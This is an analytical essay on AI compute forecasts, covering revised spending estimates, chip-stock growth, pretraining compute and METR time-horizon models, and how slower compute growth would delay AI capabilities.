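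SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of compute by less than its forecast of spending. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) reports that the new forecast for 2030 has 15% less total chip area and 12% less memory than the old one. It also has chip area growing by 80% in 2028 and 57% in 2029, while spending grows by 21% and 5%, so the price per square millimetre would fall by about a third in each of those years. SemiAnalysis expects memory to become cheaper and Nvidia to accept lower profit margins. It cut its expected price for Feynman Next, a future Nvidia chip, from about $191,000 to $118,000.

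So a 40% cut in spending need not delay compute growth for long. If chip area were growing 30% a year, a 15% shortfall would take about seven months to make up. Cheaper chips would also be easier to pay for, though lower profits would give suppliers less reason to build factories.

December's revision is harder to explain by prices. SemiAnalysis cut its forecast for new capacity in 2028 from 50.5 GW to 38 GW, with OpenAI accounting for 6 GW of the cut. It also lowered its forecast for accelerator spending that year to $590 billion. 金融界 reports that this is 19% below a 2027 forecast of $726 billion. Compared with November's forecast of $627 billion for 2027, the fall would be 6%. Either way, SemiAnalysis now expects spending to fall in 2028, and it may lower its forecasts for 2029 and 2030 if revenue does not recover. It also warned that OpenAI could have trouble paying its debts by 2028,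 but thought a much stronger model could reverse this.

Rental prices are further evidence of this. Rents had been rising earlier in the year, but SpaceX then cut rents for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by 20% to 35%, and Anthropic chose not to renew its lease on some of SpaceX's older chips. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply.

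Investors are still funding AI. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November in the largest initial public offering in history. SemiAnalysis left its forecast for Anthropic's compute unchanged. Tony Kim, who manages an AI fund at BlackRock, thinks the market has overreacted. He says share prices now imply that AI investment will peak in 2027 and then stay flat or fall, even though chip companies' profits are multiplying. Two weeks later, SemiAnalysis' own forecast for AI investment was close to that.

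### Faster construction, government money and higher revenue

Colossus shows that a determined company can build a data centre much faster than usual. Companies can also apply for permits before they have funding, and open a large site one building at a time. Such measures shorten the lead times in the middle rows of Edelman and Ho's table, but do little to shorten those in the last two, which depend on ASML's delivery times and the construction of chip factories. Edelman and Ho accept that the effect could be half as large as they estimated, but still expect lead times to cause a slowdown.

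A government could pay for capacity without waiting for revenue, which could remove the pauses between investments. A trillion dollars spread over four years would be less than 1% of American GDP a year. Edelman and Ho think an "AI Manhattan Project" might also shorten construction, though they have little evidence on how much time extra money can save. Extra money would save the least time on EUV machines.

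Patel makes the most optimistic case for revenue. 龙 reports in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场* that, before the November cut, Patel predicted that running AI models for users would become a bigger market than oil, worth several percent of GDP. He argued that compute would stay scarce because each new model can do many more useful tasks, so demand grows faster than supply. On that view, chipmakers could safely build many more factories.

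Even if AI stopped improving, chipmakers could still expect considerable demand. You and Bye estimate that if OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue passes $300 billion by August 2027, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry, because businesses will keep adopting existing models. Spending 60% of that revenue on compute would come to $600 billion a year, which is less than the nearly $1 trillion invested in AI worldwide in 2026.

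Patel's forecast would support more spending. If AI revenue reached 3% of the world economy, or a little over $3 trillion a year, the same share of revenue would pay for about $1.9 trillion of compute. At 5%, it would pay for about $3.2 trillion. Spending could then double or triple from its 2026 level, which would take about 1.3 or 2.1 years at the 70% annual growth of the largest cloud companies. After that, spending could grow faster than the economy only if AI kept taking a larger share of the economy.

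## Checking whether growth has already slowed

By late 2026, the total computing power of newly sold AI chips was growing 2.5x a year, down from about 6x in 2023. The compute used in the largest training runs may still have been growing 5x a year, but outsiders could not confirm this because most companies no longer published the figures.

### The series and their blind spots

Most of the usable data come from Epoch AI, including its estimates of companies' AI chip stocks in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

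| Series | Growth per year | Period | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | About 5x | Since 2020 | Companies rarely disclose them |
| Pretraining alone | About 2.5x | Models of 2024 to 2026 | Nesov inferred it from chip counts |
| New AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5x | Since 2024 | Covers five chip designers |
| World stock of AI chips | About 3x | 2025 | Leaves out chips sold before 2022 |
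| OpenAI's compute stock | About 4x | 2024 and 2025 | No figure yet for the end of 2026 |
| Spending on compute by Anthropic and OpenAI | 4x and 3x | Latest trend | Measures dollars, not chips |
| Largest single site | 3.3x | Since August 2024 | One site is not one training run |
| Investment by the largest cloud companies | About 1.7x | Recent years | Includes buildings and non-AI equipment |

The spending and chip figures fit together well. Epoch AI finds that each dollar spent on AI chips has bought 1.49x more performance every year since 2023. If spending on chips grows as fast as the cloud companies' total investment, computing power should grow by

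1.7 × 1.49 = 2.5x a year

which matches the growth in chip sales. The spending may be hard to sustain, though. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, five large cloud companies were on track to invest more than their operations brought in by the third quarter of 2026. They would then need to borrow, raise money from shareholders or use their savings to keep investing at that pace. SemiAnalysis' autumn cut to its spending forecasts is a warning about 2028 and says little about growth in 2026.

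Estimates for individual companies are rough. OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its power capacity over several years, and even its chip stock at the end of 2025 could be from 1.25 million to 2.2 million H100-equivalents. If Epoch AI's central estimate for the end of 2024 is right, that stock grew by a factor of 3.2 to 5.7 in 2025. The range for Google DeepMind is wider, from 1 million to 2.5 million, because Google does not say how it divides its chips between DeepMind and its other businesses.

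The trend for the largest site is based on only ten record-holders. When Epoch AI varied the data to allow for errors in its estimates, the growth rate ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x a year. Pilz and colleagues found growth within that range, 2.5x a year, for leading AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. These data therefore can't show whether growth at the largest sites has sped up, slowed or stayed the same.

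Counting FLOP also misses some improvements. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while its computing speed grew 2.6x. Running agents depends heavily on memory and the links between chips, so a chip can become much more useful for running them without a matching rise in FLOP per second.

### Undisclosed training runs

The largest training run with a reasonably well-supported compute estimate is still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the compute used in the largest run had kept growing 5x a year, it would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether one of them has trained a model with that much compute.

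For most closed models, Epoch AI has to guess training compute from prices, comments by executives and comparisons with other models. In its list of large models, it labels its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 "Speculative" and gives a likely range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a fourfold spread.

An error that large could hide a slowdown for years. Suppose growth in training compute fell from 5x to 3x a year. After n years, the largest run would be smaller than the old trend implied by a factor of (5/3)ⁿ. That factor reaches four when

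n = log 4 / log (5/3) = 2.7 years

A forecaster with several models to compare could notice a slowdown sooner, unless all the estimates came from similar assumptions. Chip sales are a better early indicator because companies have to report their revenue every quarter.

Rough estimates for 2026 are consistent with the old trend. Nesov thinks Anthropic probably pretrained Mythos 5 with about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If reinforcement learning used the same amount, the total would be 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about what we would expect for the largest run in July 2026 if compute had grown 5x a year since Grok 4. Both the pretraining figure and the amount used for reinforcement learning are guesses.

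### Has growth in world capacity fallen from 3.4x to 2.2x?

Europe 2031 describes a slowdown in the growth of worldwide AI capacity as "already observable", and says annual growth has fallen from 3.4x historically to around 2.2x today. It measures capacity in gigawatts, whereas Epoch AI mostly uses H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's table of quarterly chip sales lists each chip's rated power and speed, so the slowdown can be checked in both units.

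The table covers Nvidia and Google for both 2023 and 2024. The combined rated power of all their chips sold since 2022 grew 3.5x, from 1.0 GW by September 2023 to 3.6 GW by September 2024. The chips' combined computing speed grew 4.0x over the same year. Both growth figures are somewhat too high, because the table leaves out chips from before 2022 that were still running.

The world's stock of AI compute, measured in H100-equivalents, roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's figures imply that computing speed per watt improves by about 1.34x a year. Dividing 3 by 1.34 shows that the stock grew about 2.2x when measured in gigawatts.

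So Europe 2031 is about right. Growth has slowed by either measure, from roughly 3.5x to 2.2x in power and from 4x to 3x in computing speed. Growth in 2025 was still faster than the AI Futures Project had expected. In April 2025, the project forecast growth of 2.25x a year in H100-equivalents until the end of 2027.

The slowdown does not show that chipmakers have reached a limit, however. Most of it is a delayed effect of the boom that followed ChatGPT. Sales of new computing power grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 became widely available, and have grown about 2.5x a year since. The stock keeps growing faster than sales for a few years after such a boom, then gradually slows to match them. If the stock tripled to 20.2 million H100-equivalents in 2025, about 13.5 million of those were new. With sales still growing 2.5x a year:

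New chips in 2026: 13.5 million × 2.5 = 34 million

Growth in the stock in 2026: (20.2 + 34) / 20.2 = 2.7x

The same calculation gives 2.6x for 2027. Growth in the stock therefore falls from 3x to 2.6x in two years without any further slowdown in chip sales. A forecaster looking only at the stock could mistake this decline for a new shortage.

Growth of 2.5x a year is also close to the pace before the boom. Epoch AI's older Nvidia-only series shows total computing power growing about 2.3x a year from 2019, which suggests that the growth in 2023 was unusual.

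Sales growth may have slowed a little further since 2024. Epoch AI finds some evidence of this, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Sales can also change quickly. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI. Their combined computing power doubled because the mix also shifted toward more powerful models.

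A lull in sales can wrongly suggest that growth has slowed, as Nvidia's did in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 71,000 H100-equivalents in the second quarter and 77,000 in the fourth, growth of 8% in six months, or 1.2x a year. Nvidia was just starting to sell the H100 at the time. In the fourth quarter of 2023, it sold 450,000 H100-equivalents, almost six times as many as a year earlier.

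### Has pretraining slowed?

In the October 2026 update to his article for 80,000 Hours, Todd wrote that growth in pretraining "has slowed somewhat". He attributes this to companies finding better uses for their compute, above all reinforcement learning, and not to pretraining having stopped working. Reinforcement learning took a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and the majority by late 2026.

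A change of this size would slow the growth of pretraining compute even if total training compute stayed on trend. At 5x a year, the total grows 25-fold in two years. If pretraining's share falls from nearly 100% to 50% over that time, pretraining compute grows only 12.5-fold, or 3.5x a year. If the share falls to 30%, pretraining compute grows 2.7x a year.

Nesov's estimates also show a slower period, then a recovery. He works out how many chips a leading company could use for pretraining and assumes the chips run for three months at 40% of their top speed.

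| Year of model | Largest pretraining run (FLOP) | Growth from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | – |
| 2024 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 10x |
| 2025 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 3x |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 2.2x |
| 2027 (forecast) | 6 × 10²⁷ | 4.6x |
| 2028 (forecast) | 2 × 10²⁸ | 3.3x |
| 2029 (forecast) | 8 × 10²⁸ | 4x |
| 2030 (forecast) | 1 × 10²⁹ | 1.3x |
| 2031 (forecast) | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 2.2x |

Growth was slowest for the models of 2026, which he thinks companies trained on chips from earlier generations. He expects growth to pick up as they move pretraining to Blackwell and then Rubin chips. He forecasts that the lasting slowdown will come after 2029.

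Nesov suggests another reason companies held back. The servers of 2024 could quickly run a model with about 1.1 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). A model sized to make the best use of that year's training compute would have had about 4.2 trillion, and would have been slow and expensive to run. Newer servers with far more memory have removed that limit.

Both explanations fit what OpenAI did. Its GPT-4.5 was a very large pretrained model, but OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, according to Epoch AI's Josh You, quoted by Transformer. OpenAI then pretrained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. If GPT-5 had followed the pattern of earlier GPT models, it would have used about 10²⁷ FLOP.

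Anthropic's Mythos is the best evidence that larger pretraining runs still improve models. It scored well above trend on a combination of benchmarks, and Todd writes that the leading explanation is a much larger pretraining run.

Todd's statement is therefore probably correct, but it is weak evidence that growth in total compute is slowing. It matters more for predicting future growth. Reinforcement learning compute grew very fast because it started from almost nothing, but it now makes up most training compute, so it can grow only about as fast as the total.

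### Nesov's 5 GW test

Nesov proposed judging the next few years by whether any company has a 5 GW training system by the end of 2028. From 2022 to 2026, the power of the largest training systems grew about sixfold every two years, and their computing speed grew about twelvefold. The largest systems of 2026 use about 1 GW, so 5 GW in 2028 would roughly continue the trend. When he proposed this test, he thought 2 GW was more likely.

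If power only doubles between 2026 and 2028, and chips again do twice as much work per watt, computing speed grows fourfold in two years. That is 2x a year, compared with about 3.5x on the old trend.

Epoch AI's construction data suggest that no single site will be close to 5 GW at the start of 2028. The largest site Epoch expects by then is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents. That much compute would need about 4 GW at the efficiency of OpenAI's chips in 2025, or a little over 2 GW if efficiency keeps improving at the recent rate.

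A company could still pass the test by linking several sites. In 2026 Nesov estimated that a leading AI company would have about 17 GW in total by late 2028 and could use 5 GW of it to pretrain one model. He took the growth in that total from a SemiAnalysis forecast, and SemiAnalysis has since cut its figures for 2028. The test works best if it counts all the power used for one training run, wherever the chips are. If it counted only the largest campus, a shift to linked sites could look like a slowdown.

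### Earlier false alarms

In January 2022, CSET expected growth to slow because of the cost of training, the limited supply of AI chips, and the congestion that occurs when thousands of processors exchange data. It compared recent growth with OpenAI's 2018 estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing 11.5x a year. CSET was right that this pace could not last, and average growth in its own figures was already less than half that rate.

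But growth did not keep falling. Later in 2022 OpenAI trained GPT-4 with more than 60 times the compute of GPT-3, its largest model of 2020. All three obstacles were real, but companies still had ways around them. Investors were willing to pay far more after ChatGPT showed how many people wanted to use AI. Chipmakers could still switch advanced capacity from phones to AI. Engineers managed data congestion between chips well enough to run 24,000 of them together.

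In 2024 one forecaster gave a 33% chance that growth in the number of training chips would slow sharply right after GPT-5. The largest data centres at the time used about 150 MW. The forecaster assumed that GPT-5 would need about 250 MW and its successor about 2.5 GW, and that a data centre of that size would take years to build. If that tenfold increase took four years, the number of chips would grow only 1.8x a year.

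Builders moved faster than that. The largest site in May 2026, in New Carlisle, had 1.1 GW of power, about seven times as much as the largest site two years earlier, or growth of 2.7x a year. Developers had also started to train models across several data centres, and the forecaster later added a note that the prediction was probably wrong for this reason. GPT-5 was a poor marker anyway, because a model's name is weak evidence of its size.

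**The pretraining plateau of late 2024.** In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Many people concluded that AI progress was stalling.

These reports conflated three questions, namely whether companies were still increasing pretraining compute, whether more compute still reduced a model's prediction errors, and whether smaller errors still made the model more useful. Companies had released no model with much more pretraining compute than GPT-4 for well over a year, largely because training systems with 100,000 H100s did not exist until late 2024. The full benefit of that compute took about another year to appear. According to Nesov, the first models to combine roughly ten times GPT-4's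 pretraining compute with modern reinforcement learning were probably Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025.

As the reports claimed, a bigger pretrained model was no longer enough by itself to impress users. But they were wrong about AI progress, which soon sped up because of reinforcement learning. They also gave little information about the supply of compute. The number of H100-equivalents sold grew rapidly throughout 2024.

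More recently, construction figures also raised fears of a slowdown. Uptime Institute's *US capacity growth stumbled in 2025* (2026) reports that developers added 25 GW of planned data centres to the US pipeline in the last quarter of 2025, about half the previous quarter's total. Capacity under construction in North America's main markets fell from 6.4 GW to 6 GW over the year. Yet the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. Announcements vary widely from quarter to quarter, and many of the largest AI sites, including those in New Carlisle and Abilene, are outside the main markets that the construction figure covers.

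### Signs of a lasting slowdown

Nvidia has released a major new chip generation about every two years, and price-performance improves in bursts. It barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell. A growth rate measured over less than one full generation is therefore unreliable. Faster progress in model capabilities, such as the recent speed-up in time horizons, doesn't rule out a slowdown in compute growth, because better methods can make up for it.

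The next apparent slowdown may come in 2027. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of that year, when several very large projects are due to open. These signs would help to tell a lasting slowdown from a gap of that kind:

- Sales of new AI computing power grow less than 2x over a full year in which Nvidia is shipping Rubin chips in large numbers. Weak sales before then could just mean that customers are waiting for Rubin.
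- Spending on chips stops growing too. If spending keeps rising while growth in computing power dips, the next generation of chips will probably restore it.
- No site has clearly overtaken Colossus 2 by the middle of 2028. The projects to watch are QTS Cedar Rapids, due in November 2027, and Hyperion, due in January 2028. A delay to one of them would mean little. In 2025 Epoch AI did not expect Hyperion until late 2029 or 2030, so these dates can move by years in either direction.
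- Compute at OpenAI and Anthropic grows no faster than the world total for a year or more. That would suggest they can no longer gain share.
- Chipmakers cancel or postpone orders for EUV machines due in 2029 and 2030. They would have little reason to do this during a lull of a few quarters, and it would limit chip production for years afterwards.

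## Converting slower compute growth into slower AI progress

Compute affects AI progress both through training runs and through the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Suppose training compute grows 4x a year and algorithms improve 3x, so effective compute grows 12x. If compute growth fell to 2x and algorithms kept improving at 3x, effective compute would grow 6x a year, and a gain that used to take one year would take 17 months. If the exponential growth rate of algorithmic progress also halved, to 1.7x a year, the same gain would take two years.

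So a forecaster needs to know how much algorithmic progress depends on compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) answers this for one measure of progress, the length of the tasks AI can complete.

### Measuring progress by time horizon

METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI models, introduced the time horizon measure in March 2025. It pays professionals to do a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating each model's chance of success on a task to how long the task took the professionals. A model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter version.

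A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which AI usually finishes several times faster. The model's even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human testers are new to each task, so their times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who already knows the project.

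Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, or 3.3x a year.

### From compute growth to horizon growth

Whitfill and colleagues start with two equations. The first is

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the gain from better algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation describes research:

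dA/dt = k · A^(1−β) · E^λ

The left side is the speed at which algorithms improve. E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much additional experiments help, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and k is a constant. Economists use the same equation for research in general, but usually with researchers as the input. Whitfill and colleagues use only compute because they assume that a shortage of experiments holds back progress more than a shortage of people. This assumption also excludes the possibility that AI speeds up progress by doing the research itself.

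Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, g_A:

g_A = k · E^λ / A^β

This rate is constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which means that λ · g_E = β · g_A, or

g_A = (λ/β) · g_E

If compute for experiments grows half as fast, algorithms will eventually improve half as fast. At recent rates of compute growth, half of this adjustment happens within months, though it would take somewhat longer once compute growth had slowed.

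For the first equation, let s be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Then

g_Y = s · (g_C + g_A)

If companies keep dividing their research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, both grow at the same rate, g. Substituting for g_A gives

g_Y = s · (1 + λ/β) · g

The 1 in the brackets is the direct effect of compute through larger training runs, and λ/β is its indirect effect through better algorithms. If s stays constant, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at steady, nearly equal rates, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that s has been constant.

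That inference is less certain than the algebra. OpenAI's staff also grew steadily over the same years, so two straight lines on a logarithmic chart can't show that compute caused the growth. And s may not stay constant, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge.

### The evidence from Llama and Qwen

To test whether s is constant, they compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Developers had trained the models in each family with the same methods but different amounts of compute. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and estimated other horizons from benchmark scores.

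If s is constant, each family should form a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales, and all the lines should have the same slope. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups of results, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The lines flattened a little at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same data, so the ratio of data to model size varied between models. Adjusting for this raised the share explained to 95%.

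The slope was 0.454, so the time horizon gets 2.8 times as long with ten times as much effective compute, and doubles with 4.6 times as much. Whitfill and colleagues also used the slope to estimate how fast algorithms had been improving. They got 3.5x a year, which is close to earlier estimates, but their 95% range of 1.9x to 37x is so wide that the agreement is weak evidence.

Two families are not much evidence for a forecast that extends into the 2030s. Both also date from 2024, before reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became a large part of training, so they can't show how time horizons respond to compute used that way.

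### Halving compute growth

Halving a growth rate means halving the number of doublings in a year. Growth of 4x a year is two doublings, so halving the rate leaves one doubling, or 2x a year. Under the proportional rule, a time horizon that had doubled every seven months would then double every 14 months.

For example, take a target of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the longest 50% horizon of any public model at about 27 hours. Reaching 2,000 hours requires a 74-fold increase, and

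log 74 / log 2 = 6.2 doublings

At seven months each, 6.2 doublings take 3.6 years. At 14 months each, they take 7.2 years.

The 80% horizon is much shorter, about three hours in September 2026 according to 80,000 Hours, so it needs 9.4 doublings. The two starting figures come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough.

| Time to reach 2,000 hours | At 50% success | At 80% success |
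|---|---|---|
| Compute growth does not slow | 3.6 years | 5.5 years |
| Compute growth halves after two years | 5.2 years | 8.9 years |
| Compute growth halves at once | 7.2 years | 10.9 years |

The delay equals the number of doublings remaining when compute growth slows, multiplied by the extra time each one takes. A slowdown therefore delays long tasks and high reliability the most. If compute growth halves after two years, the delay is 1.6 years at 50% success and 3.5 years at 80%.

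### The delay under OpenAI's own projections

Whitfill and colleagues applied the same rule to OpenAI. They estimated its past research compute from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and took its future spending from company projections to 2030 that The Information had reported. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate, and that after 2030 compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate.

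On these assumptions, OpenAI's compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI completes one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the trend implies. The seven-year delay must extend well past 2030, when OpenAI's projections end, so it depends heavily on the growth assumed after that.

The delays would be longer if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real. When Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve that let s fall as compute rises, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability increased from two years to seven. But Todd mentions the view that an AI able to do month-long tasks will already have most of the skills for year-long ones. If so, s would rise and the delays would be shorter.

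### Todd's estimates and the research workforce

In his article for 80,000 Hours, Todd gives a rougher conversion. If compute growth falls to about 50% a year, progress that used to take two years would take three to five. If growth in the research workforce also slows dramatically, it would take five to seven years.

He doesn't show a calculation, but the equations above produce similar ranges once they include researchers. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues replace E with a mixture of compute and staff, using estimates of about two-thirds for the weight of staff in OpenAI's research and 0.95 for λ/β. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6x a year. The table is based on these figures and on compute growth falling to 1.56x a year, as in Todd's pessimistic case for chips. The lower number in each range is for initial compute growth of 3x a year, and the higher is for 4x.

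| What happens to algorithmic progress | Time needed for two years of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|
| It continues at 3x a year | 2.8–3.2 years |
| It slows with compute, but staff keep growing 1.6x a year | 3.9–4.8 years |
| Staff growth slows in the same proportion as compute growth | 4.9–6.2 years |
| Staff numbers stop growing | 6.0–7.3 years |

The first two rows match Todd's three to five years, and the last two match his five to seven. The low end of his range is hard to defend, because it requires algorithms to improve as quickly as before despite far less growth in experiments.

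The proportional rule changes little when researchers are included. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Researchers matter a lot in this version, but they account for only a small part of past growth because their numbers have grown much more slowly than compute.

The evidence on workforce growth is crude. OpenAI's staff grew tenfold between 2021 and March 2025, or roughly 1.8x a year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind more than tripled their staff over the same period. The number of machine-learning papers has doubled about every two years, or 1.4x a year. None of these figures measures how many people work on improving leading models, because employee totals include sales and support staff, and most papers have little to do with the largest models.

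Even at 1.6x a year, OpenAI would grow from 3,000 employees in 2025 to about 330,000 by 2035. Todd expects the research workforce to grow easily until the end of the decade, then more slowly in the early 2030s unless AI can replace researchers by then. Compute and hiring could well slow together, since the same investors pay for both, so five to seven years is the better estimate of the delay if the slowdown comes from a shortage of money. If it comes from a shortage of chips, companies could keep hiring for a while and the delay would be shorter.

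### Faster progress without faster compute growth

The proportional rule predicted progress poorly in its first year. In January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days for models released since 2023. By November, Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing 10x a year. If compute alone explained a change in doubling time from seven months to 3.6, compute growth would have risen from 4x a year to about 15x. But OpenAI's compute stock grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, and sales of new AI chips grew no faster than before.

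**A one-time gain from reinforcement learning.** If reinforcement learning improves performance on METR's tasks more than the same amount of pretraining does, its rising share of training compute since 2024 would have raised time horizons quickly without faster growth in total compute. Doubling every four months from January 2024 to November 2026 would give 8.5 doublings, compared with 4.9 at the old pace of one every seven months. The extra 3.6 doublings would have taken about two years at the old pace. Once reinforcement learning could no longer take a larger share, horizons would go back to doubling every seven months, but from a level 12 times as high as the old trend would have reached.

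Progress across different kinds of tasks supports this explanation. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. It found no speed-up on a test whose format AI companies had not focused on in their reinforcement learning, but it had too little earlier data on that test to be sure. METR's newest tasks show a similar gap. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

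The timing fits this explanation less well. If the growing share of reinforcement learning were the only cause, progress should have begun to slow as that share approached its limit, but the latest doubling time is shorter than January's estimate. The benefits of reinforcement learning may arrive with a delay, since companies are still learning how to build good training tasks, or something else may now be contributing.

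Better training methods may have permanently increased how much each tenfold increase in compute lengthens time horizons. The assumption that compute alone limits research also looks less safe than it did in 2025. After METR studied Anthropic's research in October 2026, Davidson (2026) concluded in *Updates from METR report* that extra research labour, much of it from AI, had roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of compute. He thinks this rules out the strongest claims that compute limits research, but that a shortage could still slow research later. The finding is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

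If either change is permanent, the proportional rule could still hold, but progress would slow from a faster starting pace. If progress now depends less on compute, the rule overstates the delay.

Some of the apparent speed-up could come from the tasks used to measure it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, so its successors passed through this easy range in 2023 and 2024.

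This can't explain the growth since then, because the best models had reached about an hour by March 2025. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend either. When they estimated the models' underlying ability without converting it to human time, the results were almost identical to METR's chart after rescaling.

The doubling time also changes little when analysts treat the human times differently. METR's original method ignores people's failed attempts and treats each task's human time as exact. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) corrected for both and found that the doubling time changed by at most 10%, too little to turn four months into seven. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which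 might affect the doubling time.

METR's older tasks were too easy for the newest models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November figures come from a set with longer tasks, but performance on checkable tasks of any length may be a poor guide to performance on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied.

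### Applying the rule to the faster trend

The speed-up makes the published delays out of date. Whitfill and colleagues projected from a seven-month doubling time, so in their forecast compute growth slowed before AI could complete one-month tasks. At the new pace, the best public models would go from 27-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month, about 167 hours, in under ten months, before compute growth is likely to slow. The four-year delay at 50% reliability would then disappear, and a slowdown would affect only longer tasks.

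Under the proportional rule, halving compute growth now would lengthen the doubling time from 3.6 months to 7.2, almost exactly the pace of 2019 to 2025. In Todd's pessimistic case for chips, compute growth falls from 4x a year to 1.56x, which would lengthen the doubling time to about 11 months. If the recent speed-up was a one-time gain that ends at about the same time, the doubling time would instead rise to about 22 months.

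The delay would be longer for real work, because more doublings would remain when compute growth slowed. A 33-fold gap between benchmark tasks and real work is about five doublings. If both kept improving at the same rate, real work would trail the benchmarks by 18 months at the present pace, and by three years if that pace halved.

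## Allowing for data, training methods and automated research

Estimates of how much a compute slowdown would delay AI usually assume that extra compute stays as useful as it is now and that people do the research. Both assumptions could be wrong. Developers are running short of text to train on, which would lengthen the delay. AI that did all of its own research could eliminate most or all of it.

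### How much text a training run needs

Pretraining compute depends on the size of the model and the amount of data:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters the model uses on each token, and D is the number of tokens. For any amount of compute, some ratio of tokens to parameters gives the best model. DeepMind's Chinchilla study put that ratio at about 20, and Meta later measured 40 for Llama 3. If the ratio stays fixed, a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much text.

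Most leading models are now sparse, meaning each token passes through only some of the model's parameters. Sparse models give better results for the same compute but need more text, probably because each part of the model sees only some of it. Measurements in *Slowdown After 2028* show that a model using one-eighth of its parameters at a time needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, which uses them all. A model using one thirty-second needs about six times as many. Applied to Meta's ratio of 40, these multiples give 120 and 240 tokens per active parameter.

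The table applies these ratios to Nesov's estimates of the largest pretraining runs.

| Pretraining run | Dense model | One-eighth active | One thirty-second active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026: 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 93 trillion tokens | 160 trillion | 230 trillion |
| 2028: 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 370 trillion | 630 trillion | 890 trillion |
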